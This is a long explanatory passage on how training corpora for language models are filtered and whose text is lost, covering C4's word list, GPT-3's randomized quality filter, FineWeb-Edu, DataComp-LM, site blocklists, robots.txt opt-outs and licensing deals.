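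Dodge and colleagues recreated C4 with and without the word list. The list reduced the number of documents by about 8 per cent, from 395 million to 365 million, but reduced the number of tokens (words and punctuation marks) by 21 per cent, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The removed documents were therefore longer on average, at about 1,400 tokens compared with about 430 for those that remained.

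Long documents fare worse because they have more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose that one word in 5,000 of harmless prose is on the list. If the words occur independently, a document of n words survives with probability

(1 − 1/5,000)^n,

which is 92 per cent for 400 words but only 37 per cent for 5,000. A rule aimed at pornography therefore also falls heavily on long reports and book chapters.

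To see what the removed pages were about, the team sorted a random 100,000 of them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the other 69 per cent may still have been harmful, since the list also contains racial slurs and the team did not read every page.

The team then tested whether pages that mention particular groups of people were more likely to disappear. For each of 22 patterns of identity words, it calculated the pointwise mutual information,

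PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ],

which is zero if mentioning the group has no bearing on removal and positive if the two go together. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the strongest association with removal, ahead of words for race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents, they judged that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was therefore the kind of material that the list was supposed to catch, but the losses included pages about same-sex marriage.

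The results for dialect are starker. A program trained on 60 million tweets and US census data classified each document by the variety of English it most resembled. The word list removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. The nearly sevenfold difference between the highest and lowest rates is too large to dismiss easily, although the program may misclassify ordinary web pages because it was trained on tweets.

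The word list explains only part of the shortage of African American English, which made up 0.07 per cent of the finished corpus and would have made up about 0.11 per cent without the list. Most of the shortage arose earlier, either in the crawl or in the other rules, unless the tool failed to recognise the dialect on web pages. The corpus was also geographically uneven. Just over half of a sample of its pages came from servers in the United States. Servers in India hosted 3.4 per cent as many pages as those in the United States, and servers in Nigeria 0.03 per cent, although site owners in both countries may rent servers abroad.

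The rules also let in odd material. Google's patent search supplied more text than any other website, and up to about a tenth of the patents were machine translations. Hateful writing can also pass if it avoids the listed words. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists. They predict that models trained on corpora filtered this way will work badly for the people whose writing is missing, but they did not test this by training models with and without the list.

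They could run the audit because Google had published its rules and the word list was public, unlike the lists that N2H2 and its competitors had sold to libraries. Recreating C4 from Google's instructions still cost thousands of dollars, so they put copies online for others to inspect.

### GPT-3 and the weighted lottery

GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, needed far more text than Reddit's links could supply. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how the company reduced 41 monthly portions of Common Crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, mainly with a classifier trained to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from unfiltered crawl pages. The classifier gave each page a score between 0 and 1, and a high score meant that the page's words resembled those of the trusted sources. Votes that Reddit users had cast by 2017 had shaped WebText, so they could now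 affect the selection of pages that nobody had posted on Reddit.

OpenAI did not set a fixed cut-off. According to the paper's appendix, its program drew a random number for each document and kept the document if

np.random.pareto(α) > 1 − score, with α = 9.

The function comes from NumPy, a mathematical library for the Python programming language, whose documentation gives the density of the draw as α/(x + 1)^(α + 1) for x ≥ 0. Integrating this from t upwards gives a probability of (1 + t)^(−α) that the draw exceeds t. With t = 1 − s, a document with score s therefore survives with probability

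P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−α).

NumPy's version of the Pareto distribution starts at 0. The textbook version with a minimum of 1 would let practically every document pass, because no draw falls below 1. The table also shows the results for α = 3, which the research group EleutherAI chose for *The Pile* (2021), a public corpus that used the same rule.

| Score | Chance of survival, GPT-3 (α = 9) | Chance of survival, *The Pile* (α = 3) |
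|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 29.6% |
| 0.9 | 42.4% | 75.1% |

OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring documents, with a few unusual ones for variety. A poem or forum post that looked nothing like Wikipedia therefore had a small chance of being kept, whereas a fixed cut-off would have excluded it. But even a page with a score of 0.9 was more likely to be rejected than kept. Because the outcome depended on a random draw, the page's owner could not have learned from the rule alone why it was missing.

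The value of α sets how strict the lottery is. OpenAI chose 9 to match the scores its classifier gave WebText. EleutherAI chose 3 because this left the amount of text it needed. In its trials, α = 1 kept 59 per cent of the text, α = 3 kept 24 per cent and α = 9 kept 6 per cent. Whether a page met EleutherAI's quality standard could therefore depend on how large a corpus the group wanted.

OpenAI gave the Common Crawl pages that passed its randomized filter less weight in training than the sources it trusted. Those pages supplied 410 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and OpenAI used each token 0.44 times on average to train GPT-3. It used each token of WebText2, an enlarged version of WebText, 2.9 times. A page that entered the corpus through Reddit was therefore used more than six times as often as one that entered through the classifier.

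OpenAI reported that the filter improved GPT-3's predictions on several kinds of text outside the training data, but did not publish the figures. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) later gave reason for doubt. It trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text, filtered with values of α from 1 to 8. Gururangan and colleagues cite its finding that aggressive filtering made the models worse at their tasks. Baack quotes its explanation that a strict filter favours documents "superficially resembling" good ones. OpenAI's α was higher than any value in the experiment, but the two classifiers differed, so the same α may not have been equally strict in both.

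### Which school newspapers the filter preferred

OpenAI did not release the classifier, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the description in the paper. Their version distinguished trusted text from ordinary crawl pages about 92 per cent of the time. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suited the purpose because they cover similar subjects across the country, and a school's address can be matched with official data on its area.

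For 968 schools, the team estimated how the average score of a school's articles varied with each characteristic of the school or its area, holding the others constant. Schools in entirely rural counties scored about 7 percentage points lower than those in entirely urban ones. Scores were 1 point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Larger schools also scored higher. All the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, and the team calls the individual effects "relatively modest".

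Under OpenAI's lottery, however, modest differences in score produce proportionally larger differences in the chance of admission. A document that scores 0.30 has a 0.84 per cent chance of being admitted, while one that scores 0.37 has a 1.23 per cent chance. If the rebuilt classifier's scores are close to the original's, that 0.07 gap makes the second document about 46 per cent more likely to be admitted.

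Subject and style mattered much more than geography. Compared with pieces about food, among 10,000 student opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5.

Better writing by students at wealthier schools is unlikely to explain much of the difference between schools. The team did not grade the articles, but it compared the filter's scores with examiners' marks on 12,100 essays from an English-language exam and found a correlation of only 0.12. The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question, and answers about advertising scored highest. However, exam essays by foreign learners are a different kind of text from the students' articles.

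The filter also failed to distinguish reliable news from unreliable news. It gave similar scores to about 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rated highly and 7,700 from outlets that they rated poorly. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than self-published fan fiction. OpenAI never said that its filter could check facts or recognise literary merit, but developers who call the filtered text "high-quality" encourage readers to think it can.

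The schools were not a random sample, since they all used the same website template and had enough money and interest to run a newspaper online. The team thinks the poorest and richest schools would have followed the same trend, though it could not test this.

### BigScience and the speakers who chose

In 2021 a collaboration called BigScience tried to return control over training data to people. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, coordinated more than a thousand researchers, most of them volunteers. In July 2022 they released BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters.

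The organisers began with eight widely spoken languages and invited fluent speakers to help. On the speakers' advice, they widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family of African languages, and Hindi and Urdu to a broader group of Indian languages. Any three fluent speakers could then add another language if they promised to choose its sources and advise on how to process them. The project's paper on BLOOM reports that participants identified 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language or group. They recorded the sources in a shared catalogue, so outsiders could see what the corpus contained and where it came from.

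BigScience also had a plan for governing the data, proposed by Yacine Jernite and colleagues. Institutions in different countries would host data under their own laws, a separate organisation would coordinate them, and people with rights in the material would have a way to object to its use. The project ran out of time to build all of this, but it did ask some providers for permission, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate until late so that it could follow each one's terms.

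The finished corpus, ROOTS, contained 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. English made up about 30 per cent. Letting speakers choose the text made the selection better informed, but they could choose only from what existed in digital form, and the Niger-Congo languages still supplied less than 0.1 per cent of the corpus.

French research agencies provided computing time worth about €3 million to train BLOOM. Training on any other corpus of the same size would have cost about the same. BigScience's approach required extra labour to find sources, record their licences and negotiate with their owners. Volunteers did most of this work unpaid. A company would have had to pay for it, but could instead download C4 or *The Pile*'s version of Common Crawl for free.

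Another reason few developers followed, according to Baack, is that most thought hand-picked sources were too small and too uniform to produce a good model on their own. Even BigScience took 38 per cent of ROOTS from OSCAR, a multilingual version of Common Crawl, though it asked fluent speakers to set the filters for each language. Hugo Laurençon and colleagues, who described the corpus, said that leaving the crawl out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. Widespread training on Common Crawl thus gave later developers a reason to use it too.

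## Borrowed blocklists and learned quality filters, 2023 to 2026

Developers who trained on Common Crawl often used other people's lists to decide which pages to leave out. Two of the best-known public corpora exclude sites on a blocklist that a French university maintains for web filters. OpenAI consults a US government list of markets for pirated goods. By 2024, developers were also using language models to rate the quality of pages, then training small classifiers to predict those ratings.

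### The Toulouse list

Université Toulouse Capitole offers a free collection of site lists for filtering web access, which Fabrice Prigent maintains. The university's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), a mirror of the collection, had more than 60 categories in October 2024. Many cover harmless sites, such as banks, cooking sites and 4,574 news outlets, which a network manager might block for other reasons. A few are allowlists. One contains about 2,900 educational sites for libraries, and another has 20 sex-education sites that filters may mistake for pornography.

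The pornography category is by far the largest, with 4.6 million entries, up from about 2 million in January 2020. In the collection's notes, Prigent says the entries come from a robot, other databases, his own additions and contributions from more than a dozen named people. He warns that "mistakes may exist" and asks anyone who finds one to email him. The collection is more open than the commercial filters of the 1990s, because site owners can read it and know whom to contact. But they would first have to realize that a web filter in Toulouse affects what AI models learn, and a correction comes too late for any corpus that a developer has already built.

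In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the French company LightOn used the list to build RefinedWeb, a corpus of five trillion tokens for the Falcon language models. The team chose ten categories, including pornography, phishing, dating and online chat, and tried them on 832 million pages (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*). The list matched 6.04 million pages, or 0.73 per cent. The team then inspected every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages, and removed blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites from its version of the list. Fewer than 100 domains were wrongly blocked, but their pages made up a significant part of everything the list removed.

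The check could find only large mistakes, so it would have missed a clinic with 40 pages that was wrongly on the list. The team looked only at entries that matched more than 4,000 pages each. With 6.04 million matches in total, that was at most 1,510 of about 4.6 million entries.

The RefinedWeb team also checked web addresses for suspicious words, more carefully than the builders who ban the string "sex" outright. It excluded addresses that contained an unmistakable term anywhere, even inside a longer word, but words such as "porn" had to appear as whole words. For milder words such as "sex" or "escort", it excluded an address only if at least two of them appeared. The clinic with "essex" in its domain name would therefore have passed.

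The team also blocked Wikipedia, Reddit, GitHub and other popular sources, because it wanted to test ordinary web pages on their own and expected other developers to add those sources separately. A corpus's blocklist can therefore include sites that its builders thought highly of.

Hugging Face used the Toulouse list again for FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) cites the university's list and describes no corrections to it, although its first author had led the work on RefinedWeb. FineWeb may therefore exclude any blogging platforms that the RefinedWeb team had restored.

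### A trade list and a contractor's spreadsheet

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company uses the US Trade Representative's list of Notorious Markets for Counterfeiting and Piracy "as a signal" when deciding which persistent copyright infringers to exclude, both from the pages it crawls itself and from public datasets such as Common Crawl.

The wording leaves open whether OpenAI excludes every listed site and whether it also excludes unlisted ones. The summary names no excluded site and no other evidence that OpenAI weighs. A site's owner can therefore find out whether the US government has listed the site, but not whether OpenAI excluded it because of the listing. To get the site removed from the list, the owner would presumably have to persuade trade officials, who have no responsibility for training corpora.

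In July 2025 *Business Insider* found a spreadsheet from Surge AI, a company that hires gig workers to prepare training examples. It listed which websites the workers could use and which to avoid when helping to fine-tune Anthropic's model Claude. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that shapes how a model answers. Anthropic said it had not known about the list.

Price (2025), in *Here’s the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic’s AI*, quotes the story's count of more than 120 permitted sites, including Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports more than 50 forbidden sites, including *The New York Times*, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

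Differences in quality are unlikely to explain why the list permits Harvard and forbids Stanford. According to Tom's Guide, copyright or licensing concerns are a more likely reason, and Reddit was suing Anthropic over its use of data. If so, Surge AI did not apply those concerns consistently. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the financial research firm Morningstar were all on the permitted list, but told *Business Insider* that they had no agreement letting Anthropic train on their data.

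The spreadsheet guided only what workers consulted as they wrote prompts and answers, so a forbidden site could still have entered Claude's main training corpus. It matters more as an example of how hard it can be to find who is responsible. Anthropic said that its vendor, Surge AI, had made the document "without our involvement", according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. Surge AI declined to comment on that point. Complaining to Anthropic would not have helped Stanford, because Anthropic had never seen the list. The public learned of it only because Surge AI had left the file in an open Google Drive folder.

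### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

Unlike these lists, which apply to whole sites, a learned quality filter scores each page and can remove far more. The FineWeb team published details of the filter it built to extract a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu. The team first used Meta's language model Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.

The team prompted Llama to build up the score one point at a time. A page earned one point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and a second for covering such material superficially or in a disorganised way. The third point required a coherent text that introduced "key concepts relevant to school curricula". The fourth was for pages resembling a chapter of a school textbook, and the fifth was for outstanding teaching material that wasn't too complex. The team focused the prompt on material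 for schoolchildren because it didn't want Llama to favour highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

The Essex clinic's page on mastitis would probably get one or two points. It could help a mother in pain, but it has little to do with a school curriculum.

Llama was too large to run on all of FineWeb, so the team trained a small classifier to imitate it. An existing program turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The classifier then calculated

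score(x) = w · e(x) + b,

where e(x) is the embedding of page x. Training adjusted the weights w and the constant b until the results came close to Llama's ratings on 410,000 of the pages. The team rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages that reached 3.

On the 50,000 pages held back for testing, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 82 per cent. This measure combines precision P, the share of accepted pages that deserved acceptance, with recall R, the share of deserving pages that the classifier accepted:

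F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If precision and recall were equal, 18 per cent of the pages the classifier accepted would have failed under Llama's ratings, and the classifier would have rejected 18 per cent of the pages that passed under those ratings. Llama's ratings served as the correct answers, so the test did not measure how often a teacher would have agreed with either program.

Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H100s. The filter kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 9 per cent. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a cut-off of 2 instead of 3 would have kept 5.4 trillion. The higher cut-off therefore excluded another 4.1 trillion tokens, about three times as many as FineWeb-Edu contains.

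The FineWeb team then trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the score rose from 33 to 37 per cent, a bigger improvement than it looks because guessing alone scores 25 per cent. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 per cent. FineWeb-Edu also reached about 33.6 per cent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, whereas Matrix, the next-best public corpus, needed 300 billion, so discarding most of the text can save most of the cost of training a model to a good exam score.

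A filter for school lessons unsurprisingly improves results on school science. The gain is real, but it is weaker evidence of a model's usefulness to someone drafting a lease or talking about a film. The team noticed part of this problem and chose the cut-off of 3 as a compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and on others such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

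Outsiders can at least inspect this filter, because Hugging Face released the prompt, Llama's ratings, the classifier and the filtering code. The clinic's owner could run the classifier to score the mastitis page. A spammer could also use it to keep rewriting a page until it passed.

### A contest between filters

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up *DataComp-LM*, a contest in selecting training text. They assembled a pool of 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, from all of Common Crawl before 2023. Each entrant selects text from this pool and trains a model on it using a fixed recipe. The organisers run each model through 53 tests and judge the text to be better if the model scores higher.

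The organisers ran 416 baseline experiments. They tried ranking pages by links, asking a language model whether a page was helpful, and several other methods. The best filter was a simple classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words, provided that they chose its good and bad examples carefully. Changing details of the filter could raise a model's MMLU score from 35 to 44 per cent with the same amount of training. Human judgements of quality did little to help find the best training text, so a librarian's skill at recognising a good book may not transfer to this task.

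Small trials predict large ones fairly well. Across ten selection methods, results from models with 412 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with results from models with 6.9 billion. The smaller model takes 26 processor-hours to train and the larger one 3,700, so a builder can test many filters on small models before choosing one. It is much harder to test with so little computing for harms that the benchmarks don't measure.

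After deduplication and all the other steps, 3.8 trillion tokens remained, 1.6 per cent of the pool. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on them scored 64 per cent on MMLU. Meta's slightly larger Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent but took 6.6 times as much computation to train. A company that gave up such filters for reasons of fairness would have to accept a weaker model or pay considerably more for training.

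Builders can also learn from training tests that they are discarding the wrong pages. When the FineWeb team removed near-copies across all its snapshots, about 90 per cent of the oldest material disappeared. The team trained one model on what remained from a 2013 snapshot and another on the discarded text, after removing copies within that text. The model trained on the discarded text did better, because the surviving pages contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. The team went back to removing copies from each snapshot separately. It also rejected C4's rule about punctuation at the end of lines, which would have removed about 30 per cent of the tokens, and wrote a milder one that removed 10 per cent.

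Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, had already trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and *The Pile* to compare training with and without filters. To filter for quality, they removed the pages rated worst by a classifier that Google had used for two of its own models. The models trained on filtered text generally answered questions better, despite learning from less of it. But the researchers could not predict from the characteristics of the text which subjects would benefit, and concluded that no single filter suits every purpose.

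These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that a strict GPT-3-style filter made models worse, but the classifiers and the amount of available text differed. Keeping 1.6 per cent of 240 trillion tokens still leaves plenty to train on, whereas the same cut would leave very little of *The Pile*. A strict filter can evidently help or harm, so builders have to test each filter on the corpus it will be used on.

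### Whose pages the filters drop

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose web pages filters remove, using the "about" pages on which people and companies describe themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl and extracted each creator's interests, occupation and location where they could. They then ran ten common filters, six for quality and four for detecting English, on another page from each site.

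One of the six was a set of rules on length, symbols and repetition from Gopher, an early DeepMind language model. RefinedWeb and FineWeb both reuse these rules. The table gives the share of pages the rules removed for the groups at each extreme.

| Grouped by | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the site | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Creator's occupation | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
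| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

Subject and occupation made far more difference than region, much as they had for the school newspapers that Gururangan and colleagues had studied. When the researchers read pages from fashion sites and online shops that the language filters had scored poorly, they found mostly product names and specifications. The original pages had probably relied on pictures. Removing such pages loses little prose, but it still leaves the corpus with less about crafts that people mainly explain visually.

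The language filters treat each page as being in one language, so they can remove English text from countries where writers mix English with another language. The four filters mostly rated the same subjects as least English, so switching between them would not help much.

Classifiers that compare pages with Wikipedia or other trusted text often favoured certain subjects, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier does too. According to the FineWeb team's own analysis, it favours education, history and politics and reduces the share of business, law, entertainment and travel. A solicitor's page, which is among the most likely to pass Gopher's rules, is therefore among the more likely to be rejected by FineWeb-Edu for low educational value.

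The team also tested how well models trained on each corpus could predict various kinds of text. It measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words among which a model is choosing at each step. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ) ),

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Lower values are better.

| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
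|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets, White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets, African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The educational filter made models better at predicting scientific papers and much worse at predicting tweets. The model trained on FineWeb had 2.5 times as high a perplexity on African American English as on White-aligned English, and with FineWeb-Edu the ratio rose to 3. Most of the gap therefore predated the educational filter, though FineWeb's own earlier filters may have contributed to it.

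In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public corpora for African American Language, their term for the variety of English that many African Americans speak. Using the kind of classifier that Dodge and colleagues had used to study C4, they found it in 0.12 per cent of documents in RefinedWeb, about 0.01 per cent in the DataComp-LM corpus, 0.03 per cent in FineWeb and 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu. A FineWeb document that the classifier marked as African American Language was therefore roughly thirty times less likely than average to reach FineWeb-Edu.

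That ratio probably overstates the loss, because the classifier made many mistakes. Three native speakers read 1,054 documents from C4, mostly ones the classifier had given a high probability of containing the dialect. They recognised the dialect in 45 per cent of the documents it scored just above 50 per cent, but in only 23 per cent of those it scored highest. Many of the documents in which they didn't recognise it were lists of search terms or rappers' names. A filter for teaching material would also remove such lists, so part of the thirtyfold drop comes from removing junk.

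Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, especially in song lyrics and social media posts. These tests are better evidence of bias than each variety's share of the finished corpora, because they compare how the same filter treats both.

Keeping more of the existing material would not fully solve the problem. The study suggests that more than a quarter of C4's African American Language texts may be unsuitable for a model to reproduce, and that they reinforce harmful stereotypes. But its three readers barely agreed on which texts were inappropriate and did not agree at all on which reinforced stereotypes, so the figure is uncertain. The study cites this disagreement as a reason to involve more speakers of the dialect in building models.

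Learned filters produce large, well-measured gains, at least on exam-style benchmarks. There is also good evidence about which pages they remove, but weaker evidence about how those removals affect people who use the models. Perplexity on tweets suggests that a model may understand some users less well, but it doesn't show that those users get worse answers. Most commercial developers mix several sources and add later rounds of training, so a gap in one filtered corpus may shrink before a product is released.

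Builders can keep much of the benefit of quality filters with less loss by ranking pages within each topic. *Olmo 3* did this, comparing travel pages with other travel pages and not with science lessons. This protects whole subjects from removal, but a page in an uncommon dialect could still rank near the bottom of its topic.

### Removing unsafe text

Developers also filter out text they consider unsafe. OpenAI says it filtered GPT-6 Astra's training data for safety. It says its screening for illegal content may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files' digital fingerprints with those of known illegal files. OpenAI does not say how much it removed or how much of that was legitimate.

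Longpre and colleagues also tested the effect of filtering out toxic language. They scored pages with Perspective, a Google tool trained on people's ratings of comments on online forums, and removed pages that scored above various thresholds. The resulting models produced less toxic text but did worse on the question-answering tests. Filtering for quality improved the test results but made the models' text more toxic. One reason is that toxic pages scored higher for quality, on average, than harmless ones. Books scored highly for quality and also contained the most toxic language, so a strict toxicity filter will tend to remove novels along with abuse.

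Removing dangerous technical knowledge probably involves a similar trade-off, because vaccine researchers write about the same pathogens that an attacker might use. Lists of sites offer little help. The Toulouse collection's category for sites that explain how to make bombs and other dangerous materials contains only 50 entries and was not among the ten that RefinedWeb's builders chose. A classifier that judged individual pages could find much more of this material, but it might also exclude chemistry and microbiology textbooks.

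## Site owners and licensors as gatekeepers, 2023 to 2026

Filters can only sort pages that a crawler has fetched, and since 2023 many site owners have told AI companies not to crawl their sites. Some then sold access to particular companies. Libraries and archives are debating whether to restrict their collections too.

### What a robots.txt file can refuse

A robots.txt file contains groups of rules, each addressed to named crawlers or, with an asterisk, to crawlers in general. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a crawler with its own group follows that group and ignores the general one. If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers may fetch everything.

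A site owner therefore has to know the name of each crawler they want to block. After OpenAI announced in August 2023 that owners could refuse its training crawler, GPTBot, many news sites did so. But a robots.txt file that blocks only GPTBot still lets Anthropic's ClaudeBot fetch the same pages and Common Crawl's CCBot archive them. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million sites in five European countries. Among those that refused AI crawlers by name, the share that also refused CCBot ranged from 18 per cent in Hungary to 53 per cent in Poland.

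Large developers mostly comply with robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. But chatbots can also get pages in other ways. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 20 websites that showed each visiting crawler different details, such as a different home town for the same person. The researchers then asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the details in the answers to identify which crawlers had supplied them. Some chatbots drew on crawlers that their makers had not disclosed, and many used crawlers that posed as ordinary browsers. Once a site had been indexed, blocking crawlers or even taking the site offline did little to keep its content out of answers.

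A refusal also doesn't remove pages from existing corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages in FineWeb-Edu from the million most visited sites. More than 20 per cent of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that were blocking Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. A developer with an old copy can still train on those pages, but a newcomer that obeys robots.txt can't collect them.

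### How much owners have withdrawn

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, made the first large study of how websites' robots.txt files and terms of service changed over time. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used archived copies up to April 2024 to track 14,000 domains that supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute.

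In mid-2023 about 1 per cent of the text in the three corpora came from domains that fully barred at least one AI-related crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 per cent. For the largest domains, the share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent within a year, and for the news sites among them it rose from 3 to nearly 45 per cent.

These figures count text as restricted if its site barred even one crawler, so they overstate what any single developer lost. Of the text from C4's largest domains, 25.9 per cent came from sites that barred OpenAI, 9.8 per cent from sites that barred Google's AI crawler and 4.1 per cent from sites that barred Meta's. Terms of service restricted far more text, about 45 per cent of C4, but they often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file, and most crawlers ignore the terms.

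Later studies count sites instead of text, and their results depend heavily on which sites they choose. Mehri and colleagues, who sell measurements of visibility in AI answers, read the files of software and finance startups backed by Y Combinator.

| Study | Sites | Date | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Thousand most visited | 2025 | 25.2% (GPTBot) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Million most visited | 2025 | 10.6% (GPTBot) |
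| Lawenda | Czech sites | October 2026 | 3.8% (AI training) |
| Lawenda | German sites | October 2026 | 0.7% (AI training) |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 start-ups | October 2026 | 3.2% (any training crawler) |

The difference between Czech and German sites reflects one hosting company's default much more than owners' views of AI. In August and September 2026 Shoptet, which hosts online shops, appears to have added a line refusing AI training to its customers' robots.txt files. Shop owners can change the setting, but about 60 per cent of Shoptet's Czech shops carry the line. Without that line, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.8 to 0.8 per cent. Where owners must turn on a refusal themselves, at most 2.1 per cent do. A hosting company's default can therefore withdraw thousands of shops from training, or leave them in, without most of their owners making a decision.

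Lawenda's national lists came from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block it. To measure the gap, he also drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official register. Of those he could reach, 4.3 per cent refused AI training, compared with 2.9 per cent on the Common Crawl list. Anyone who uses Common Crawl to count refusals will miss many of them.

Some owners block crawlers at the server, which robots.txt does not show. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) describes visits to 6,648 popular sites in October 2026 under the names of various crawlers. When the visits came from a university network, 17.7 to 27.8 per cent of sites blocked each AI crawler, compared with 5.7 per cent for an unknown research bot. Sites blocked fake search crawlers about as often as AI crawlers, so some servers may have detected that the names were false.

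### A shared signal in place of a list of names

The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, has a working group on a common way to state preferences about AI, but the group has moved slowly. In spring 2026 its chairs cut the plan back to a minimal version without the most disputed terms. The group had set August 2026 as its target for a proposed standard, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. The August draft, Keller and Thomson (2026), *AI Preference Vocabulary*, still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect the group's consensus.

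In late October, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would support a simpler signal proposed by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic (Cooper 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* keeps the grammar of robots.txt but lets a site owner address a group of rules to a purpose, such as AI training, instead of a crawler. The owner no longer has to learn the names of each participating company's crawlers.

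The companies will not all treat the signal alike. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply it to grounding, in which Gemini uses retrieved pages to support an answer. Microsoft will stop accepting its older tags as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them must switch. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to support the signal "in the coming months" and says it is keeping its existing crawler controls. The signal is voluntary, although European law gives some refusals legal force.

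### Licences and who gets them

*terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for automated consent and payment, calls robots.txt "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". Large publishers have combined robots.txt with licensing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and *Bild* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but not other popular AI crawlers, which they attribute to licensing agreements. The newspapers available for training a model may therefore depend on which company builds it. Reddit made separate deals with OpenAI and Google, each reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million, according to Klonick and DiResta.

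New deals between publishers and AI companies were apparently becoming scarce by autumn 2026. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, quotes a publishing executive who said talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. Media consultant Katya Gorchinskaya considered the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. Both speak from the publishers' side, and Pachal advises media companies, so a count of signed deals would be better evidence.

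Payment is also shifting from large contracts to charges based on use. TollBit says more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its software, which charges crawlers for access. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, first let site owners charge for each crawl, then switched in July 2026 to paying them when their content contributes to an answer. Pachal cites an analysis of 548,000 pages in which only about 15 per cent of what ChatGPT retrieved reached its final answers. A publisher paid only for content that reaches an answer would earn nothing from the rest, even if it helped the system understand the question.

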